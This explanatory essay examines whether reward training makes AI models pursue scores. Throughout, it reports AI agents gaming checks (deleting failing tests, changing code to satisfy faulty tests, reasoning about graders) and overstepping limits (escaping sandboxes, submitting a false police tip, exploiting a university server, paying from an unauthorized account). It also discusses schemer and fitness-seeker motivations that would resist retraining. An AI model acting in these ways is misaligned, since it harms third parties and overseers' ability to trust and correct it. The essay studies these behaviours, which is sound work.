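All of these cases assume that the agent can't alter the scorer, but an agent with tools may be able to. If a program fails three of its ten tests, it scores 0.7. If the agent finds the test files and deletes those three tests, the same program scores 1.0. The score is no longer a fixed function of the program, because it also depends on what the agent did to the tests.

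The developer can restore the test files before scoring, or keep them on another machine. If they restore everything only after scoring, deleting tests will still raise that attempt's score, but it won't help the next attempt. A change that survives the reset can affect the scores of later attempts, and perhaps of other agents. An agent that could edit stored ratings might affect a reward model that developers haven't built yet.

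Freezing a reward model doesn't rule out tampering. Its parameters are still stored in a file, and its scores pass through other programs and may be logged. A chatbot policy that can only produce text for the scorer can't alter any of these, but an agent that can run commands on the same machine might be able to. The mathematics of training against a fixed function applies only while the function stays fixed, and with such an agent, that depends on file permissions.

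Permissions and barriers sometimes fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The model was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning environments. It flagged 9.2 million for a closer look by Claude and found no other case as severe.

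Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports a narrower check of recent internal evaluations that used the company's own sandbox tools. Models had made use of various sandbox configuration errors, but the company found no example of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside resources. These findings show that a diagram separating the agent from everything else can misrepresent the boundary between them, though they don't show an agent changing its own score.

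The company has since added a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment or unexpected internet access, and blocks the action before it runs. Under the causal-path test, such a block cuts the path. If developers used it during training, a blocked attempt to reach the scorer could not earn reward through its effects, although the policy might learn to make attempts the classifier misses.

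### A false tip to the police

A set of incidents from 2026 shows why an AI agent's having changed something in the world doesn't imply that training selected it for making changes of that kind.

On July 18, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), the model used the site's form to say it might have information about a case. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* adds that the tip mentioned someone matching the description near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. The model's instructions prohibited logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting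 forms. The site marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators.

The tip had a lasting effect because it put a false statement into the site's records. But Claude Haiku 4.5 had already finished training, so that effect can't explain why the model sent the tip. Training could have selected such behaviour for its effects on the police only if earlier outputs had similar effects and their scores depended on those effects. A simpler explanation is that training had rewarded completing tasks on web pages, and submitting a form usually completes one. Anthropic's reading of the transcript is that Claude seemed to be producing example content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone, though the company says further analysis may change its view.

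The tip was one of several cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories, including submitting sensitive forms and working around restrictions to reach data that required a fee, and judges that their impact was minimal. Some look like mistakes about what an action would lead to. In another evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page. Those submissions also had real effects, which the model seems not to have foreseen.

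In other cases, training may have contributed more. When a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in a script on the university's server, used it to run commands there, and finished the calculation. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in its report persistence, meaning that Claude works around restrictions when it can't complete a task as given. Training could easily produce this. Suppose tools fail in a fifth of the training tasks and only finished work earns a point. A policy that always finds a workaround then averages 1.0 points per task, compared with 0.8 for one that stops and reports the failure.

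*Search Engine Journal* and the *Los Angeles Times* don't settle whether that happened. A Russian-language article, *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026), likens the behaviour to reward hacking and reports that the company is still revising its training environments so that they don't reward models for getting around restrictions. This is some reason to suspect that earlier environments rewarded it, but it isn't proof, because a company would sensibly make such a change whatever the cause.

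Anthropic could test whether the existing scores select for workarounds by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with those scores and one with scores that reward an honest report of a broken tool as much as a workaround. If the second copy works around restrictions much less often, then the existing scores had been selecting for workarounds, but only for ways past the obstacles in the training tasks. The university's server would have played no part in the training, just as the Philadelphia police played no part in the training of Claude Haiku 4.5.

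## What does the trained model aim at?

Even if Anthropic's scores did reward workarounds, that wouldn't show what Claude was pursuing when it used one. The headache replies raise the same problem. A policy might give the reassuring reply out of a habit of warm phrasing, because it aims to calm the reader, or because it aims at whatever the reward model scores highly. It might also aim at something else, such as influence after its release, and write high-scoring replies to get there.

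A frozen reward model can't distinguish these policies, because it scores only their text, which is the same. To tell them apart, we need a situation that separates things that went together in training, much as Sober's drinker tries whiskey without ice. Suppose a user writes that soothing words from doctors always frighten them. A policy that aims to calm its reader should now drop the soothing words, while a policy with a habit of warmth will probably keep them. An "aim" here is whatever a policy's outputs keep working towards as circumstances change, and it needn't involve feeling or desire.

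### Does reward become the goal?

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that a program trained on reward usually doesn't end up pursuing reward. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led up to it, and those were mostly about trash, such as recognizing it and picking it up. If none of them involved the button, the presses didn't strengthen any thinking about the button. The robot may later work out what the button does, but by then it has a reason not to press it, because doing so would retrain it to press buttons and less trash would reach the bin.

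Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. Training selects for policies that get a lot of reward, but those policies may aim at something that always accompanies reward rather than at reward itself. If a robot gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, a policy that heads for red objects does just as well as one that aims at reward. Similarly, evolution favoured people who passed on their genes, but most people don't make that their main purpose.

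Textbook theorems prove that some learning algorithms converge on the policy with the highest reward, but they assume that the learner explores thoroughly, which real systems can't do. A person who never tries cocaine doesn't become addicted to it, however rewarding it would have been. Turner later specified that the post was about algorithms that adjust a policy directly, as the usual RLHF algorithms do. The post leaves open how the argument changes when training starts from a language model. This is a large gap, because a language model may have read a great deal about reward models before it is trained against one, so it could already have score-related thinking for the training to strengthen.

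In the comments, Paul Christiano replied that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to do better by following the rule "select actions that I expect would lead to reward" than by trying to complete the task, so training should favour that rule over time. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, answered that an agent might come to care about the task early on, while task and reward still coincide, and might never have the experiences that would change that. Christiano thought this would require task and reward to match perfectly in practice. Lukas Finnveden added that with human feedback they rarely will, since an AI can almost always score a little higher by working out which action people will rate best. Byrnes agreed that this matters, all else being equal, but pointed out that other features of training can favour a policy with a slightly lower reward.

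Suppose one reply comes from trying to help and another from calculating what will score well. If the two are identical, training can't favour either source. If the calculated reply scores 0.1 points higher, the formula for the best policy multiplies its odds relative to the other reply by about 2.7 at $\beta = 0.1$ and by about 148 at $\beta = 0.02$. A flawed reward model can therefore create strong pressure towards the calculated reply. But the pressure acts on the reply, however it was produced. If the reward model overrates apologies, a policy that apologizes by reflex gains as much as one that has worked out that apologies score well. Calculation has an advantage only on prompts where no reflex already produces the high-scoring reply.

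### Wanting the work or wanting the grade

In a parable from the same debate, a mother wants her child to work hard and behave well. She could raise a child who cares about those things, or one who cares about doing whatever *she would judge* to be hard work and good behaviour. The two children would act alike at first, but as the second got to know her better, he would notice flaws in her judgement. For instance, she has a crush on the gym teacher, so she slightly overrates any plan that involves time near the gym. A far cleverer version of this child might find a pattern of scribbles on a blackboard that confused her into giving him top marks. The first child would have no reason to draw the scribbles, because drawing them isn't hard work.

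The second child is a grader optimizer, meaning he chooses the plan $p$ with the highest $\text{Grader}(p)$ for the sake of that score. The grader doesn't need to be present, or even exist, because an estimate of its verdict is enough. People sometimes keep trying to please a parent who has died. Similarly, a policy could in principle keep aiming at the score a reward model would have given, long after the developers have stopped running the reward model.

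Such an agent becomes more dangerous as it considers more plans. Suppose all its plans are equally good, and the grader's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the highest-rated plan is then overrated by about 1.5 points if the agent considers 10 plans, 3.2 if it considers 1,000, and 4.9 if it considers a million. This effect is usually called the optimizer's curse.

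Critics of the parable replied that it assumes the first child already has the right values, when giving a child those values is the hard part. The mother might instead end up with a child who loves difficulty for its own sake, signs up for harder and harder courses, and fails them. Similarly, an AI rewarded for making diamonds could learn to value pictures of diamonds if pictures sometimes fooled the people giving the reward. On this view, either kind of aim can be slightly wrong, so one has to compare how wrong each is likely to be. A grader also doesn't have to be perfect, as long as this particular agent can't find its mistakes.

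Defenders answered that a child who values hard work has a reason to avoid fooling himself about it, while the other child has a reason to look for ways to fool his mother. This seems right about the children, but a developer still needs to know how to train a model that resembles the first child rather than the second.

Training against a grader doesn't by itself produce a grader optimizer. A simulated robot that learns backflips from people's ratings may just learn to do backflips. Overoptimization doesn't show that a policy aims at the score either, since it also happens with DPO, which has no separate scorer to aim at.

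### Three explanations for the same scores

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model, a way of predicting which motivations training will produce. It starts from a causal diagram in which an AI's action affects its reward, and the reward affects how much influence the motivation behind the action will have after deployment. A motivation is "fit" if it leads to actions that preserve its own influence.

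In their example, a coding agent's reward combines passed tests with a reward model's score. Suppose passing the tests earns 1 point and the reward model adds up to 1 more. An honest program averages 1.5 points, while one that hardcodes the answers the tests expect and comes with a confident summary gets 1.9. *Fitness-Seekers*, a later post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes three families of motivation that could lead an agent to the higher score. A fitness-seeker aims at reward or something close to it, such as the reward model's score. A schemer wants something else, such as long-term power, and collects reward so that training won't change its motivation. A kludge is a collection of habits, such as hardcoding an answer whenever the tests reveal it and always sounding confident in a summary.

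All three get 1.9 points, so a developer can't tell from the training scores which one the agent has. Depending on which it is, the agent could behave very differently in other situations. The table gives simplified predictions for two of these situations and separates pursuing influence after deployment from pursuing reward.

| What the agent pursues | It can give itself maximum reward, but developers will then discard it | Developers deploy it and stop scoring |
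|---|---|---|
| Reward on the current task | Takes the reward | May act as though training were still going on |
| Influence after deployment | Declines | Tries to stay in use |
| A long-term goal of its own | Declines | Pursues the goal when it safely can |
| No single thing (a patchwork of habits) | Depends on the habits | Repeats them, whether or not they still help |

Redwood Research calls the situation in the middle column an "honest test", because the developers really would give the agent control of its reward inside an isolated system. But the agent might not believe them, and training against the result could just teach it to distrust such offers.

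Training may favour fitness-seekers and schemers over models with many separate habits, because both have a single goal that applies to every task. But a schemer also has to keep track of why it is seeking reward. Training never requires that extra step, so the step may disappear. Redwood Research stresses that fitness-seekers are far from certain to emerge at all.

The later post also widened the category. Earlier discussions had concentrated on agents that seek reward for a whole task, but an agent might seek only the reward that follows its current action, which reinforcement learning calls the return:

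$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

If the only reward comes at the end and $\gamma$ is 1, every action has the same return, so ordinary RLHF can't distinguish these two aims. An agent that seeks influence after deployment may be harder to detect than an agent with either aim, because it would give up reward to avoid attention. Developers who notice signs of reward-seeking and keep training until the signs disappear could end up with such an agent.

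How far ahead a score-seeker has reason to plan depends on how much work it thinks a single score covers. An elaborate scheme would gain it little if each reply is scored separately, but taking control of the scoring could be worthwhile if it treats months of work as one task with one score. Its aims may also change after deployment. Redwood Research suggests that even a weak long-term goal could become dominant when a model reflects on what it wants, and that shared memory might spread the change to other copies. The behavioral selection model describes how motivations compete during training, so it can't predict the result of such reflection.

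### What models do when they expect a grader

Developers can produce something like score-seeking on purpose. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, first taught a language model about flaws in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also began exploiting flaws it had only been told about. A general tendency to write whatever it believes reward models score highly would explain this, while a separate habit for each trained flaw would not. Because the team set out to create this tendency, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces it.

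Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026) looked for a related sign, "metagaming", in the reasoning model o3. Metagaming means reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the task as described. They studied a stretch of ordinary reinforcement learning that was meant to improve o3's abilities and came before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which o3 wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent over this stretch, although the training included no alignment tests. In one transcript it wrote, "we only care about grade for this conversation". It also sometimes searched its surroundings for the grader it assumed was there.

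Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, which also occurred on tasks where the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. Incentives did make a difference. In one quiz, o3 talked more about being evaluated as training went on when its instructions said that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, but not when they said that scoring *below* it would.

More talk about graders, or metagaming, didn't consistently come with more misconduct, and it's unclear how to interpret it after safety training. In a test of whether o3 would falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent of samples between the end of this stretch of training and the released model, while misconduct fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. The model may have found better reasons to behave well, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about graders. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from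 62.1 to 58.3 percent. In samples of recent ordinary use, OpenAI confirmed metagaming in only about 0.01 percent of conversations with its coding agent and 0.03 percent of ChatGPT's turns.

A model can think about a grader without aiming at the grade. A comment on the LessWrong post *rl creates split personas* compares thinking about a grader to taking an exam, where good students lay out their answers in the way they expect will earn marks. Students who love the subject do this too.

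The 2026 post *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, defends something close to the patchwork explanation and distinguishes reflexes left over from training from flexible pursuit of reward. Its example is Anthropic's Claude Opus, which habitually makes its work look more successful than it is. It is easy to get the model to recognize that a particular user dislikes this, but nearly impossible to get it to stop. If the model were trying to please the user, or to convince a judge that the user was pleased, this information ought to change what it does. Its behavior looks more like a reflex, as with the mouse that keeps turning right after the cheese has moved.

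Schoen objected in the comments that experiments show models adapting to what they believe a grader will reward. nostalgebraist already accepted this, and they mainly disagreed about how much of a model's everyday behaviour it explains. Both could be right if models seek high scores mainly when they see signs of grading. Another commenter suggested that a model may pursue exactly what the grader rewards if it can guess what that is, but that with complex criteria and realistic tasks, the easiest way to score well may be to do what the user wants.

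An older finding seemed to show that preference training turns a predictor into something more like a planner. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo, two families of open models, before and after RLHF. The trained versions were worse at predicting text, even the kind of chat data they had been adapted to, and further training on the target text didn't close the gap. They also repeated themselves across replies to the same prompt. Among 100 replies, the most common run of ten words or word pieces appeared in 60 percent of them on average. Li and colleagues suggest that these repeated passages act as a blueprint, since a model can plan a long answer more easily if it can predict what it will write later.

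The training objective alone causes some loss of predictive accuracy. In the earlier example with three headache replies, training at $\beta = 1$ changed the probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. Prediction error is usually measured by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model seems to be choosing among. On text drawn from the starting policy, perplexity rises from 2.5 to 3.2. This would happen whether or not the policy had acquired a goal, so worse prediction is weak evidence that it has one. The blueprints are stronger evidence, but a habit of reusing safe phrases could also produce them.

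### A fault for every scorer?

A hypothesis from 2026 sidesteps the question of aims and links each method of training to a typical kind of misbehaviour.

| Source of the training signal | Predicted fault | Typical form |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating human text | Human vices | Jealousy, spite or picking fights |
| Human approval | Flattery | Telling users what they want to hear |
| An automatic check | Ruthless literalness | Breaking rules to make the check pass |
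| Approval from an AI judge | Trickery | Making poor work look finished |

Two well-known examples fit. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, trained mainly by imitation, tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife, and the GPT-4o update that flattered users was trained partly on their thumbs-up clicks. The reasoning behind the last two rows is that an automatic check can't recognize when a program has defeated the purpose of a task, but an AI judge often can, so the policy gains more by misleading the judge.

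The rows overlap. People who grade long answers often use rubrics, just as AI judges do, and AI judges may imitate human preferences. Faults can also pass from one row to another. A model trained to imitate the work of one that learned ruthless literalness from automatic checks may pick up the same fault. Yao and colleagues found that some models gave in to users' objections after training only on sample answers, so human approval can't be the only source of flattery. The study of loopholes in AI judges also found that a policy's existing habits help determine which trick it learns. The table is probably most useful as a guide to which faults to test for first.

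### Acting on people with fixed weights

A policy trained only on scored text can still affect people once someone reads its replies. It learned a lot from human writing about how words affect readers before any reward model scored its replies, and training against the reward model then made some kinds of wording more common. If replies like the reassuring one about the headache become more common, they will affect readers whatever the policy aims at.

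Deployment can also bring back the feedback that training left out. Although a policy is generally not an agent once its updates stop, a language model can still respond to new information in its prompt. Pan (2026), in *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, studies what happens when a model sees the results of its earlier outputs and tries again. Let $w_0$ be the state of the world at the start and $w_n$ its state after $n$ rounds. If $R$ measures progress on the stated goal and $S$ measures harmful side effects, then "in-context reward hacking" has occurred when

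$$R(w_0) < R(w_n) \quad \text{and} \quad S(w_0) < S(w_n).$$

In an experiment by Pan, GPT-4 wrote tweets about 100 news stories and tried to make each version more engaging than the last. Another model, standing in for the public, chose the more engaging of the new and previous versions, and GPT-4 started its next attempt from the winner. Over eleven rounds the tweets became more engaging and more toxic. Telling GPT-4 to avoid toxicity reduced the problem but didn't remove it. When Pan repeated the experiment with three Claude 3 models, the larger ones did worse.

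Feedback can also change a model's approach to a task. In one simulated case, an AI agent had to send $332 from an account that held too little money. When it tried to add funds and got another error, it looked up the user's other accounts and paid from one of those without asking. Across a set of simulated tasks, agents that recovered from more errors completed more of their work but also violated more serious constraints.

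These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and the public and the bank were simulations. *COBALT* (2026) found a similar weakness in newer models when it gave them faulty tests for their programs. The models couldn't edit the tests, so the right response was to leave a correct program alone. Even the latest models often changed their code to satisfy the tests. Training on examples with wrong feedback helped only partly.

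The feedback can also come from another frozen model. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes experiments in which one model repeatedly revised its output while another graded it. The grades kept rising as the true quality fell, the same pattern as overoptimization but without any change to the weights. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* compares three places where a system can adapt to a scorer's mistakes: its weights, the choice among its outputs, and prompts that it keeps and revises.

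A health app could create such a loop by accident. Suppose it keeps notes on which replies about headaches brought users back, and adds them to the model's prompt with a request to do better. If reassured users return more often, the notes will fill with reassuring replies and the model will write more like them. The same model would become blunter if users returned more often after blunt replies. The app as a whole passes both the causal-path test and the adaptation test, even if the model inside it was trained only against a frozen reward model. Deleting the notes would erase what the app had learned about its users, but the loop would start again with the next batch of notes.
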